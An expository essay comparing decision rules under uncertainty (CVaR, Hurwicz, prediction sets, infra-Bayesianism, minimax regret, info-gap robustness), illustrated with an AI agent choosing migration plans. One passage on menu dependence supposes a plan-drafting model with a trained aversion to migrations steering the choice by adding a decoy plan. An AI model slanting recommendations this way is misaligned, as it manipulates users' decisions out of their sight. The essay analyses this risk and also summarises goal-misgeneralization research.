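*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. It uses a single probability distribution, so an agent that trusts its probabilities can use CVaR to give more weight to severe losses.

For plan A, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 2% in which the backup is corrupt and another 3% in which there is a hidden dependency. The average loss over that 5% is:

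(0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 20) / 0.05 = 52 hours

The same calculation gives 27.2 hours for plan B and 40 for plan C, so the agent selects plan B. Averaging over all outcomes gives the expected loss, while averaging over only the worst 2% or less gives Wald's rule, because a corrupt backup is then the only outcome in that fraction.

CVaR is also a special case of maxmin expected utility. At a level of 5%, it equals the worst expected loss when each scenario may be up to 20 times as probable as the agent estimates. CVaR therefore gives some protection against risks the agent underestimates, but none against risks it assigns zero probability.

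Using CVaR requires choosing what fraction of the worst outcomes to average. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that no single level is likely to suit every use, since medical advice calls for more caution than creative writing. They trained small language models to avoid harmful responses at different CVaR levels and scored their worst responses, with higher scores for less harm. Averaged over the worst 20% of responses, a model trained at the 20% level scored 8.58, while one trained at the 90% level scored 5.57.

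Training for too cautious a level lowered scores much less on this test. A model trained on the worst 10% scored 9.14 on the average of the worst 80%, compared with 9.21 for a model trained for that level. But the score measured only harmfulness, so a safe but useless response could still score well. Liu and colleagues' solution is to train one model that takes the level as an input, so the user can set it for each task. That model scored 8.54 on the worst 20%, nearly as high as the model trained only for that level. An untrained model given the level in its prompt scored only 0.98.

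The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a simpler compromise in 1951, which needs no probabilities. The chooser gives a weight w to each plan's worst loss and 1 − w to its best:

H(plan) = w × worst loss + (1 − w) × best loss

With equal weights, plan A scores 51, plan B 29 and plan C 40, so the rule selects plan B. The weight describes the chooser's pessimism and isn't based on evidence about the backup. Hurwicz's rule also uses only each plan's best and worst outcomes, so plan B would still score 29 if a hidden dependency caused a loss of 49 hours instead of 12.

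Each of these rules has one setting that moves the choice from plan A to plan C:

| Rule | Setting | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Highest possible probability of S3 | below 8.7% | 8.7% to 75% | above 75% |
| CVaR | Worst fraction of outcomes to average | above 37% | 2.7% to 37% | below 2.7% |
| Hurwicz's rule | Weight on the worst loss | below 11% | 11% to 76% | above 76% |

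All three select plan B over a wide range, so a user who wants some caution but can't say exactly how much would often get the same plan from any of them.

### Acting on a prediction set

The level of caution can also come from data. A prediction set is a list of possible outcomes that contains the true one with at least a stated probability, such as 90%. Conformal prediction produces such sets from any predictive model. It checks the model against past cases with known outcomes and makes the sets large enough to reach the stated probability, assuming new cases resemble the old ones.

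An agent could choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss over the prediction set. Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that this is the best policy for someone who cares only about a quantile of the loss, such as the level that losses stay below 90% of the time. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that this policy ignores the remaining cases, which could be disastrous. They instead minimise the expected loss under the worst distribution that the coverage guarantee allows.

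Let α be the probability that the guarantee leaves outside the set. The worst distribution puts a probability of 1 − α on the most damaging outcome inside the set and α on the most damaging one outside it. If the outside outcome is no worse than the inside one, all of the probability goes inside. The score of a plan is therefore:

score = worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

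with the second term set to zero if it is negative.

Suppose the agent's prediction set for the migration contains only S1, with 90% coverage. Plan A scores 2 + 0.10 × 98 = 11.8 and plan B scores 8 + 0.10 × 42 = 12.2, so the agent narrowly favors plan A. If plan A lost 1,000 hours with a corrupt backup, its score would be 101.8 and the agent would select plan B. A rule that used only the scenarios in the set would select plan A both times. Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 10% also gives the first two scores, because S1 is the best scenario for both plans, but here the 10% comes from the model's record on past cases.

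Wang and Dobriban tested their method on chest X-rays from patients who were healthy or had pneumonia, COVID-19 or another lung problem. The options were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing. With moderate losses for mistakes, their method made fewer critical errors than Kiyani and colleagues' method, at a slightly higher average loss. Minimising expected loss using the model's probabilities directly gave the lowest average loss but many more critical errors. When Wang and Dobriban multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten, Kiyani and colleagues' method, which ignores outcomes outside the prediction set, became much worse as coverage fell. Wang and Dobriban's method nearly eliminated critical errors, with an average loss close to that of minimising expected loss.

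The derivation assumes that the coverage guarantee holds for each individual case, but conformal prediction usually provides it only on average across cases. An agent's prediction sets might contain the truth 95% of the time overall but much less often for unusual databases, where caution matters most. The agent would also need a record of similar tasks to calibrate the sets, and may not have one for a migration that nobody has attempted before.

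### When the truth lies outside every hypothesis

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning agents, developed mainly by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, that builds worst-case reasoning into an agent's beliefs. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses that each fully describe how its environment behaves, and shifts probability between them as evidence comes in. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020) argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that a real agent will never have the true hypothesis in its set, because the world contains the agent itself and may contain more complex agents.

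Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of an agent that watches a coin and assumes that each flip is independent, with some fixed chance of heads. The coin actually follows a pattern of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about two-thirds to the side that won't appear in the next run. More data never fixes this, because none of the agent's hypotheses describes the pattern.

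An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of the world. For example, it might specify that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the other digits open. The agent represents the hypothesis as the set of all probability distributions that fit the description, and values each course of action by its worst expected result over that set. Diffractor and Kosoy call the imaginary force that picks the worst case "Murphy". If Murphy doesn't exist, the agent does better than its guarantee. In the migration, one hypothesis might be that the documentation describes the tables correctly, with nothing assumed about the backup.

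Gelb explains the advantage with a betting game. Omega, an excellent predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer, and picks one to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10 and an incorrect one loses $1. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice of question is unrelated to his answers, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one he will get wrong, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way Omega might pick the question. Betting has a negative value in the worst case and refusing has a value of zero, so she refuses.

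Bob loses because he has ruled out the true explanation, and Ingrid would lose too if she had done the same. Infra-Bayesians answer that a partial description is easier to get right than a complete one. This is plausible, but a description loose enough to be safely true may give an agent so little to rely on that it refuses most bets.

The theory can also be defended against Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection that people who avoid unknown probabilities will sometimes pay to avoid information. This happens when the information would make them abandon a plan. Diffractor and Kosoy consider an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent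 has no probabilities for the two environments.

Before the toss, always saying "tails" guarantees an average of 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.25. If the coin lands heads, either answer might earn nothing, so an agent that considers only what can still happen has no reason to prefer "tails". An infra-Bayesian agent also counts what it would have earned on average if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. With those amounts included, "tails" still has the better worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan. The drawback is that results that can no longer happen still affect its choices.

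In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind. In one experiment, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which paid out more often. In "risky" worlds, each pull of that machine also carried a chance of losing 1,000. The agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which machine paid out more often and used worst-case reasoning about whether the world was risky.

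Worst-case reasoning gave the infra-Bayesian agent an advantage only over a Bayesian agent whose probabilities were badly wrong. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best possible policy was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1% had a shortfall of 609.6, but one that correctly put it at 99% matched the infra-Bayesian agent exactly. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's shortfall was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct probability.

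A worst-case agent can also fail to learn. In another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, the agent chose between two machines whose chance of a payout could change every round, between 30% and 70% for the first and between 40% and 80% for the second. The agent always chose the second, and would have done so no matter how often the first had paid out, because past results guaranteed nothing about the next round.

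Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study an agent facing an adversary that influences the outcome of each round within fixed limits that the agent can learn. The simpler of their two learners starts with a narrow guess about what the adversary can do, takes the action with the best worst case under that guess, and widens the guess when average outcomes fall outside it. Compared with the best result an agent could guarantee if it knew the limits from the start, the better learner's total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This learner runs efficiently when the limits are linear equations and the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient method for them almost certainly does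 not exist.

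## The case for minimax regret, and its dependence on the menu

Minimax regret selects the plan with the smallest value of:

R(plan) = max over s of [L(plan, s) − best loss in s]

The best loss on the menu in a scenario is the benchmark for that scenario. In the database migration, the benchmarks are 2 hours in S1, 12 in S2 and 40 in S3. Subtracting them from the losses gives the regrets:

| Plan | S1: all as documented | S2: hidden dependency | S3: corrupt backup | Largest regret |
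|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: migrate in place | 0 | 8 | 60 | 60 |
| B: make a staged copy | 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C: stop, ask and wait | 38 | 28 | 0 | 38 |

Minimax regret selects plan B, which is never more than 10 hours worse than the best plan. Like the worst-case rule, it needs no probabilities. But the worst-case rule selects plan C and doesn't count the 38 hours this wastes if the documentation is right. Minimax regret counts a missed gain of 38 hours the same as 38 hours of damage, so it doesn't reward inaction.

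### Savage's and Manski's defences

Leonard Savage, whose axioms support expected loss, introduced minimax regret in 1951 while discussing Wald's work. He objected that minimising the worst loss is far too pessimistic, and that it can lead people to act as though they knew nothing, however much evidence they could collect. The backup test is an example, because it has no value under the worst-case rule. Under minimax regret, an agent that could run the test would use plan C if the backup was corrupt and plan B otherwise. This lowers its largest regret from 10 hours to 6, so the test is worth up to four hours.

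Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out another weakness of the worst-case rule. If one scenario is terrible under every plan, the rule chooses between plans by their small differences in that scenario. Suppose the agent adds a fire at the data centre, in which plan A loses 500 hours, plan B 501 and plan C 502. The worst-case rule now selects plan A, the boldest of the three, because it loses an hour or two less in a fire. Minimax regret still selects plan B, because the regrets in the fire are only 0, 1 and 2 hours.

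They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every loss uniformly between 0 and 1. Minimax regret did slightly better, with an average loss of 0.329 compared with 0.343 for the worst-case rule.

The economist Charles Manski has defended minimax regret for public policy. His *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes the minimax-regret choice as "uniformly nearest to optimal among all feasible actions". His later paper on inductive risk illustrates the idea with two medical treatments whose average results are uncertain. Suppose the old treatment cures between 50% and 55% of patients and the new one between 45% and 90%. The worst-case rule considers only the lower limits, so it selects the old treatment. But the old treatment could be up to 40 percentage points worse than the new one, while the new one could be at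 most 10 points worse than the old. Minimax regret therefore selects the new treatment.

If the planner can divide patients between the treatments, Manski shows that the minimax-regret choice is to divide them in proportion to these possible mistakes. Here 80% of patients would get the new treatment, and the largest regret would fall from 10 points to 8. An agent with many similar databases to migrate could divide them between plans in the same way.

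When a choice between two options depends on data, regret is the probability of choosing wrongly times the loss from the mistake. Suppose an agent is choosing only between plans A and C, using a test that misses 10% of corrupt backups and flags 20% of sound ones as corrupt. If the backup is corrupt, the agent's regret is 10% of 60 hours, or 6 hours. If everything is as documented, the agent's regret is 20% of 38 hours, or 7.6 hours. Manski contrasts this with conventional hypothesis testing, which usually allows a 5% chance of one kind of error and 10–20% of the other, regardless of how much harm each error would do.

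### Computing regret without the whole table

Calculating regret takes more work than finding the worst-case loss, because the agent also needs the best achievable loss in every scenario. *Min-Max Regret Task Allocation and Planning of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot System* (Liang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reduce this work in a planner for teams of robots that collect resources. Each resource is certain to be in one region and might also be in several others. The planner must decide whether to send robots straight to the certain region or to explore the others.

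The planner uses branch and bound. It stores the smallest maximum regret of any complete plan so far as a bound, then checks each new plan against one possible outcome at a time. It discards a plan as soon as the plan's regret in any outcome reaches this bound. In one example, the bound is 10, and a new plan has a regret of 5 in the first outcome and 12 in the second. The planner discards the plan without evaluating the third outcome, because checking more outcomes cannot lower a plan's maximum regret.

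Finding the exact benchmark would mean solving the planning problem again for every possible arrangement of resources. The planner instead assumes, optimistically, that every region that might contain a resource does. Liang and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate never exceeds a plan's true regret. With 18 robots, planning took 0.04 seconds with pruning and 0.27 seconds without it. With 9,000 robots, it took 3.0 seconds with pruning and 17.5 seconds without it.

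They also compared the regret planner with one that sent robots only to regions certain to hold resources, as worst-case planning would. When the uncertain regions were unlikely to hold resources, exploring them wasted time and the worst-case planner did better. In the more complex environments, the regret planner did better once the chance of finding a resource in an uncertain region passed about 40% to 50%.

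An agent could use the same method for the migration if it had estimates of the three benchmarks. After finding that plan B's largest regret is 10 hours, it could discard plan A by checking only the corrupt backup, and plan C by checking only S1. The agent saves the most checks by starting with the scenario most likely to rule a plan out.

### A plan that nobody chooses

Suppose the agent drafts a plan D, which hands the migration to a data-recovery firm. If the backup is corrupt, the firm's specialists solve the problem and the company loses only 1 hour. In the other two scenarios, their procedures waste 60 hours. The regrets become:

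| Plan | S1 | S2 | S3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: migrate in place | 0 | 8 | 99 | 99 |
| B: make a staged copy | 6 | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| C: stop, ask and wait | 38 | 28 | 39 | 39 |
| D: hire a recovery firm | 58 | 48 | 0 | 58 |

Adding plan D moves the choice from plan B to plan C, although the agent doesn't choose plan D and the losses of plans B and C haven't changed. Plan D lowers the benchmark for a corrupt backup from 40 hours to 1, which adds 39 hours to the regret of every other plan in that scenario. Plan B's largest regret was already in that scenario, so it rises by the full 39 hours, while plan C's largest regret was in S1, so its maximum rises by only one hour.

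This violates a principle called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which adding an option should not change the choice unless the chooser selects the new option. Expected loss and the worst-case rule both satisfy it, because they score each plan without reference to the others. With plan D on the menu, expected loss still selects plan A and the worst-case rule still selects plan C.

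When only two plans are available, minimax regret prefers plan B to each of the others and plan D to plan C, yet with all four available it selects plan C. Anderson and Zachary construct three options for which the pairwise choices form a cycle. Using a range of probabilities doesn't remove the dependence on the menu. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who applies regret to such a range and is indifferent among three of her four actions. When one of the three becomes unavailable, she is no longer indifferent between the other two.

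Anderson and Zachary prove that someone who can add a plan with any losses can make the rule select any existing plan that is strictly best in at least one scenario. To get plan A selected, their construction adds a plan that loses 100 hours in S2 and S3 but gains 58 in S1. The largest regrets are then 60 hours for plan A, 66 for plan B and 98 for plan C. Few users would believe that a migration could gain them 58 hours. If losses can't be negative, no added plan can get plan A selected, because plan B's largest regret never exceeds 50 hours and plan A's is always at least 60. But adding a plan like D that loses less than 12 hours when the backup is corrupt is enough to move the choice to plan C.

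The problem is serious for a language-model agent because its menu is a random sample. Suppose the agent always drafts plans A, B and C, and then makes ten more drafts, each with a 10% chance of being plan D and otherwise a copy of an earlier plan. It will choose plan C if D appears, which happens about 65% of the time, and plan B otherwise, even though it never uses D. A larger sample may contain a better plan under any rule, but under minimax regret it can also change which of the old plans the agent prefers.

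The model that drafts the plans could also slant the choice. If training has made it tend to avoid migrations, it could get plan C selected by adding plan D, without misreporting anything about plan B. The agent never carries out plan D, so nobody learns whether the recovery firm would have finished in an hour. A habit of drafting overoptimistic remedies for rare failures would have the same effect, even without any intent to deceive.

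Other ways of combining the regrets also depend on the menu, unless they amount to minimising expected loss. Anderson and Zachary consider any rule that ranks three or more plans by a continuous function of their regrets that never falls when a regret rises. Changing a third plan's loss in one scenario can add the same amount to the other two plans' regrets there. Independence requires the ranking of those two plans to stay the same after every such change, which is possible only if the rule trades hours in one scenario for hours in another at a fixed rate. Those rates work as probabilities, so the rule is the same as minimising expected loss.

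### Least worst regret in British electricity planning

Planners often call the rule *least worst regret*. They have proposed or used it for flood defences, waste management and climate policy, and some studies compare its choices with those of other rules. In Great Britain, the electricity system operator used it in annual reports that recommended how much generating capacity to secure for a future winter. Anderson and Zachary examined the 2015 report, which planned for the winter of 2019–20. For each scenario, the cost of securing x megawatts was:

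cost = £17,000 × expected unmet demand in megawatt-hours + £49,000 × x

More capacity costs more to procure but makes blackouts less likely. The report considered five core scenarios and 14 variations on them, such as a more severe winter, and minimax regret gave a capacity of 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that this figure depended only on the two extremes among the 19 scenarios, neither of which was a core scenario. It was the capacity at which the regret from having too little in one equalled the regret from having too much in the other. The other 17 scenarios could have changed considerably without affecting the result, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

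They prove that this is typical. When planners choose n continuous quantities and the regret functions are suitably curved, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. The worst-case rule has the same property. With a finite list of options, more scenarios can matter. In one of their examples, with three projects and five scenarios, removing any scenario changes the choice.

Avoiding probabilities therefore makes the choice of extreme scenarios very important. In 2021, the government's panel of technical experts was concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. An agent that lists its own scenarios has the same problem, because one far-fetched scenario can influence the decision more than all the plausible ones.

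The operator also used least worst regret to decide which projects to start on the transmission network, and Anderson and Zachary warn that firms proposing projects could exploit the rule. In one of their examples, the rule approves projects X and Y if these are the only proposals. If someone also proposes project Z, the rule approves only Y. A rival firm could therefore block X by proposing Z, even though the rule rejects Z too.

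Their remedy is to measure regret against the median loss in each scenario instead of the best, because a single extreme plan has less influence on a median. With plan D on the migration menu, the median losses are 24, 30 and 45 hours. Plan B's largest regret against them is 5 hours and plan C's is 16, so the agent keeps plan B. But if the agent drafts plan D twice, all three medians become 40 hours. Plan C's largest regret is then zero and plan B's is 10, so the agent switches to plan C. Duplicates can change the choice under median regret, although they don't affect ordinary minimax regret because they leave the best loss unchanged. A model that samples many plans may well produce the same one several times in slightly different words.

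Anderson and Zachary also suggest making limited assumptions about probabilities. Planners could assume that each extreme scenario is no more likely than the core scenario it came from, and then minimise the largest expected regret under any probabilities that fit this assumption. Suppose the agent assumes only that a corrupt backup is no more likely than a migration where everything is as documented. With one or more copies of plan D on the menu, the largest expected regret is 27.5 hours for plan B and 38.5 for plan C, so the agent still selects plan B. This seems a better remedy for the migration than the median, because the assumption is easy to defend and duplicates don't affect the result.

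### Replies from defenders of regret

Some defenders of minimax regret reply that plan D is relevant. If the company could recover from a corrupt backup in an hour, then losing 50 hours under plan B is a bigger missed opportunity than it seemed before. This reply is somewhat persuasive when plan D is a real option, but much less so when plan D is on the menu by chance or nobody has checked that it would work.

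According to Anderson and Zachary, eight axioms proposed by the economist Jörg Stoye together imply minimax regret. They include a weaker form of independence, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls "Independence of Never Strictly Optimal Alternatives". Under this axiom, an added plan that the agent doesn't choose can affect the choice only if it is strictly better than every other plan in at least one scenario. The hastier staged copy, which plan B dominates, therefore has no influence. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that the axiom rules out the "decoy effect", in which people come to prefer an option because a clearly worse version of it is also available.

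The axiom also shows where an agent should look for manipulation. Only the plans that set the benchmarks can distort the regrets of the others, so the agent need only check the smallest loss in each column. In the migration, it would need to verify that the recovery firm could finish in an hour.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of independence as the behavioural sign that someone is unsure of the probabilities. If an agent does have probabilities and minimises expected regret, the expected regret of each of the original three plans is its expected loss minus 3.56 hours, the average of the benchmarks. Subtracting the same number from every plan's expected loss cannot change the ranking, even if adding plan D lowers that number. The ranking depends on the menu only when the agent has no single set of probabilities to average with. This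 explains the dependence, but doesn't make it any less of a problem for an agent whose menu is random.

A more practical reply is to fix the benchmarks before drafting any plans. If the user accepts 2, 12 and 40 hours as the benchmarks for the three scenarios, adding plan D leaves the other plans' regrets unchanged and the agent selects plan B. The proofs in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) similarly use a fixed menu, which contains every option whose utility is never above zero, so the best achievable utility is zero in every scenario.

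However, someone still has to choose the benchmarks. If they are all zero, regret equals loss and the rule becomes the worst-case rule, which selects plan C. If the benchmark for a corrupt backup is 1 hour because the user trusts the recovery firm, the rule also selects plan C. Fixing the benchmarks prevents the menu from changing the choice, but the result is then only as good as the user's knowledge of what is achievable. For routine work, the user could get that knowledge from past migrations.

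Someone using minimax regret may also make a plan before seeing data and abandon it afterwards. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* derives a version that avoids this by adding axioms to some of Stoye's. In this version, the chooser has ordinary probabilities for what the data will show and uses regret for the remaining uncertainty. An agent might use this version if it knew how often its tests gave each result but not what caused the failures.

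### When the benchmark comes from the agent's own attempts

A menu can also distort regret by leaving out good plans, because the agent can measure regret only against plans it has drafted. If the agent doesn't draft plan D, and the recovery firm is available, plan B's largest regret appears to be 10 hours when it is actually 49.

A similar problem arises in training when an agent learns the wrong goal because pursuing it usually earns the same reward as pursuing the right one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In their main example, a simulated mouse is rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner during training, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. This is called *goal misgeneralization* because the mouse still navigates well in new mazes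 but heads for the wrong place.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training for the highest average reward can allow this. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, if only 1% of training mazes distinguish the two goals, a mouse that always goes to the corner can be within 0.01 of the best average. Minimax regret avoids the problem in theory, because an adversary looks for the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result, including those where the cheese is not in the corner. Any policy within a small margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within that margin of the best average reward on every mix of mazes. An adversary that looked only for the lowest reward could instead concentrate on mazes that no mouse can solve, from which the mouse would learn nothing.

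In experiments with the corner maze, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods all worked when the share was 1%. In a harder game, where the mouse had to collect keys and use them to open chests, the results depended on how the researchers calculated the benchmark. When the benchmark was the mouse's highest score so far on a level, the more flexible of the two regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training. High scores were hard to reach by chance on the levels that mattered, so the method underestimated regret there. When a conventional algorithm calculated the true best score, the same method worked at every nonzero share that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested.

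### What a question to the user is worth

Regret can also measure the value of a fact that the agent doesn't know. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, use it this way in Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and incomplete records, and a person or a simulated user knows the missing facts. The value of a fact is:

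value = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

Here a plan's loss is how far it falls short of the best possible plan, as a fraction of the best plan's cost or profit, with a maximum of 1. A plan that nobody can carry out also has a loss of 1. The value of learning a fact is therefore the largest regret of the safest plan the agent could make without asking. If the same plan is best whatever the answer, that value is zero. In a task about blending sweets, for example, learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the expected profit but doesn't change the best blend, so learning it has no value once the agent knows the other facts.

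The value of a fact depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, one vehicle has to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40. Knowing this is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 to one that knows everything else. Knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides is worth nothing by itself, but 0.141 when the agent knows the other facts. Tang and colleagues calculate these values with optimisation software that considers every possible plan, so the values don't depend on which plans an agent drafts.

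Many of the useful facts had "twins", which sounded just as important but left the best plan unchanged. When four language models had to ask for the facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. One model asked almost nothing. Before submitting a plan, the other three learned 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of the twins. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins, so it was not choosing its questions well.

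Tang and colleagues propose an agent that uses regret to choose its questions. In the migration, asking whether the backup is corrupt would be worth 10 hours if there is no hidden dependency, and asking about a hidden dependency would be worth 6 hours if the backup is sound. These values don't depend on how likely the answers are. If the chance of a corrupt backup were one in a million, the first question would still be worth 10 hours by this measure, but about a fifth of a second by expected loss.

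## The case for info-gap robustness and other "good enough" rules

An agent can apply expected loss, the worst-case rule or minimax regret without knowing how much loss the user could accept. Other rules need that figure. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon wrote about *satisficing*, which means looking for an option that meets a requirement instead of the best one. Info-gap robustness applies this idea when the chooser distrusts the estimates. It selects the plan that can still meet the requirement under the largest error in those estimates.

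Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) argues that people who talk about maximising often have a requirement in mind. A firm's owner may want the firm to last as long as possible, but be quite satisfied with confidence that it will last another 40 years. A stockbroker may promise to maximise clients' wealth, but only need to do better than other brokers.

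### Calculating robustness

An info-gap calculation has three ingredients:

- A best estimate of whatever the agent is unsure about. In the migration, this is the 2% probability of a corrupt backup.
- A family of nested sets of possible values around the estimate. The smallest set contains only the estimate, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones. A number h, the *horizon of uncertainty*, gives the size of a set. Nobody knows how large h must be for the set to include the truth.
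- A requirement L, the largest loss the user will accept.

The robustness of a plan is the largest h at which the plan meets the requirement for every value in the set:

robustness(plan, L) = max { h : loss(plan, u) ≤ L for every u in the set of size h }

Here u stands for a possible value of the uncertain quantity.

Suppose the probability of a corrupt backup could be higher than 2% by up to h, with the extra probability coming from S1, and the user requires an expected loss of at most L hours. Moving probability from S1 to S3 replaces a loss of 2 hours with one of 100 under plan A, so plan A's expected loss becomes 5.4 + 98h. Plan B's becomes 9.16 + 42h, and plan C's stays at 40. Setting the first two equal to L and solving for h gives:

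- Robustness of plan A = (L − 5.4) / 98
- Robustness of plan B = (L − 9.16) / 42

A negative result counts as zero, and robustness cannot exceed 0.90, because S1 has only 90% to give up. Plan C has no robustness if L is below 40 and the full 0.90 from 40 upwards. In percentage points, the results are:

| Requirement (hours) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | A |
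| 10 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 0 | A |
| 20 | 14.9 | 25.8 | 0 | B |
| 30 | 25.1 | 49.6 | 0 | B |
| 40 | 35.3 | 73.4 | 90 | C |
| 50 | 45.5 | 90 | 90 | B and C |

With a requirement of 20 hours, for example, plan B is acceptable until the probability of a corrupt backup reaches 27.8%, and plan A only until 16.9%. Plan A is the most robust for requirements below about 12 hours, plan B between that point and 40 hours, and plan C at 40 hours.

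Plan B catches up with plan C at about 47 hours, and all three plans tie at about 94. Ben-Haim suggests breaking ties with a second measure, *opportuneness*, which is how wrong the estimates must be for a better-than-expected result to become possible. Suppose the user would be delighted with an expected loss of 9 hours. If the probability of a corrupt backup can be lower than the estimated 2%, plan B could achieve this with an error of 0.4 percentage points in that estimate. Plan C could not achieve it with any error, so the agent would select plan B.

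### Asking for the requirement first

The method's supporters draw one main lesson from it, that the preferred option depends on what the chooser requires. Ben-Haim calls this "preference reversal" and illustrates it with the "innovation dilemma", a choice between a familiar option and a new one that looks better but is much more uncertain. The chooser should switch if the familiar option is clearly inadequate, but has no reason to take the risk if it already does everything needed. So no general advice such as "always try to improve" can be right.

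Plans A and B pose a similar dilemma. Plan A has the lower expected loss on the best estimate, 5.4 hours, but a user who needs the expected loss to be that low has no margin, because any increase in the probability of a corrupt backup breaks the requirement. A user who can accept 20 hours can get a large margin by choosing plan B. An agent that minimises expected loss accepts plan A's smaller margin to save 3.76 hours, without finding out whether the user needs them.

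The order of the questions matters because an agent that sets the requirement itself can justify any of the three plans. It could pick 10 hours to get plan A, 20 to get plan B or 40 to get plan C. Asking the user first prevents this, and the user may find a deadline easier to state than a probability. A fixed requirement also avoids the main problem with minimax regret. Adding the recovery firm (plan D) does not change the robustness of the other plans, because each plan's robustness is calculated separately.

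If the user has no figure in mind, the agent can derive one from the lowest expected loss among the plans. *Robust Satisficing* (Long, 2023) describes a related method, in which the chooser accepts a worse result than the best available under the estimated probabilities in return for withstanding larger errors in them. A user who would accept twice the lowest expected loss has a requirement of 10.8 hours, for which info-gap robustness selects plan A. Accepting three times the lowest gives 16.2 hours and plan B. The requirement again depends on which plans are on the menu, because a new plan with a lower expected loss would tighten it.

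With a sharp requirement, a difference of one hour can change which plan is chosen. At 39 hours plan C has no robustness and plan B has 71 percentage points, yet at 40 hours plan C is the choice. Few users who say they can spare "about a week" mean to distinguish 39 hours from 40. It is better to show the user how each plan's robustness changes with the requirement, as in the table, and let them decide how much performance to trade for margin.

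### Whether the robust plan is the better bet

*What Makes A Good Decision?* proposes robust satisficing as the standard of rational choice when nobody can meaningfully specify the probabilities. It is unclear why a plan that withstands large errors should be more likely to succeed, since large errors may be very improbable.

Ben-Haim's answer starts with a choice in which one option has a known result, such as plan C, which always loses 40 hours. Plan C is certain to succeed if the user can accept that loss and certain to fail otherwise, in which case no other plan can have a lower chance of success. Either way, the agent can identify a plan with the best chance of success without knowing any probabilities.

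The argument extends to plans A and B in the worked example. If the expected loss must be within 20 hours, plan B is acceptable whenever plan A is, and also when the probability of a corrupt backup is between 16.9% and 27.8%. Plan B is therefore at least as likely to meet the requirement, whatever the agent believes about the true probability. Ben-Haim (2010) describes several "proxy theorems" that give conditions under which raising a plan's robustness also raises its chance of meeting the requirement, but acknowledges that these conditions do not always hold.

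Ben-Haim also argues that competition should eliminate those who bet badly, and points to evidence that foraging animals and investors behave like robust satisficers. This seems weaker support, because he wrote or co-wrote all the studies he cites for it and other rules might explain the same behaviour.

### Sniedovich's objection that the analysis is local

The theory's most persistent critic is Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he objects that info-gap analysis covers only values near the best estimate. He proves that the size of the full range of possibilities doesn't affect the result, as long as the range extends a little beyond the point where the most robust plan fails. With a requirement of 20 hours, that point is a probability of 27.8%, so the result is the same whether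 the agent thinks the true probability could reach only 30% or as much as 92%.

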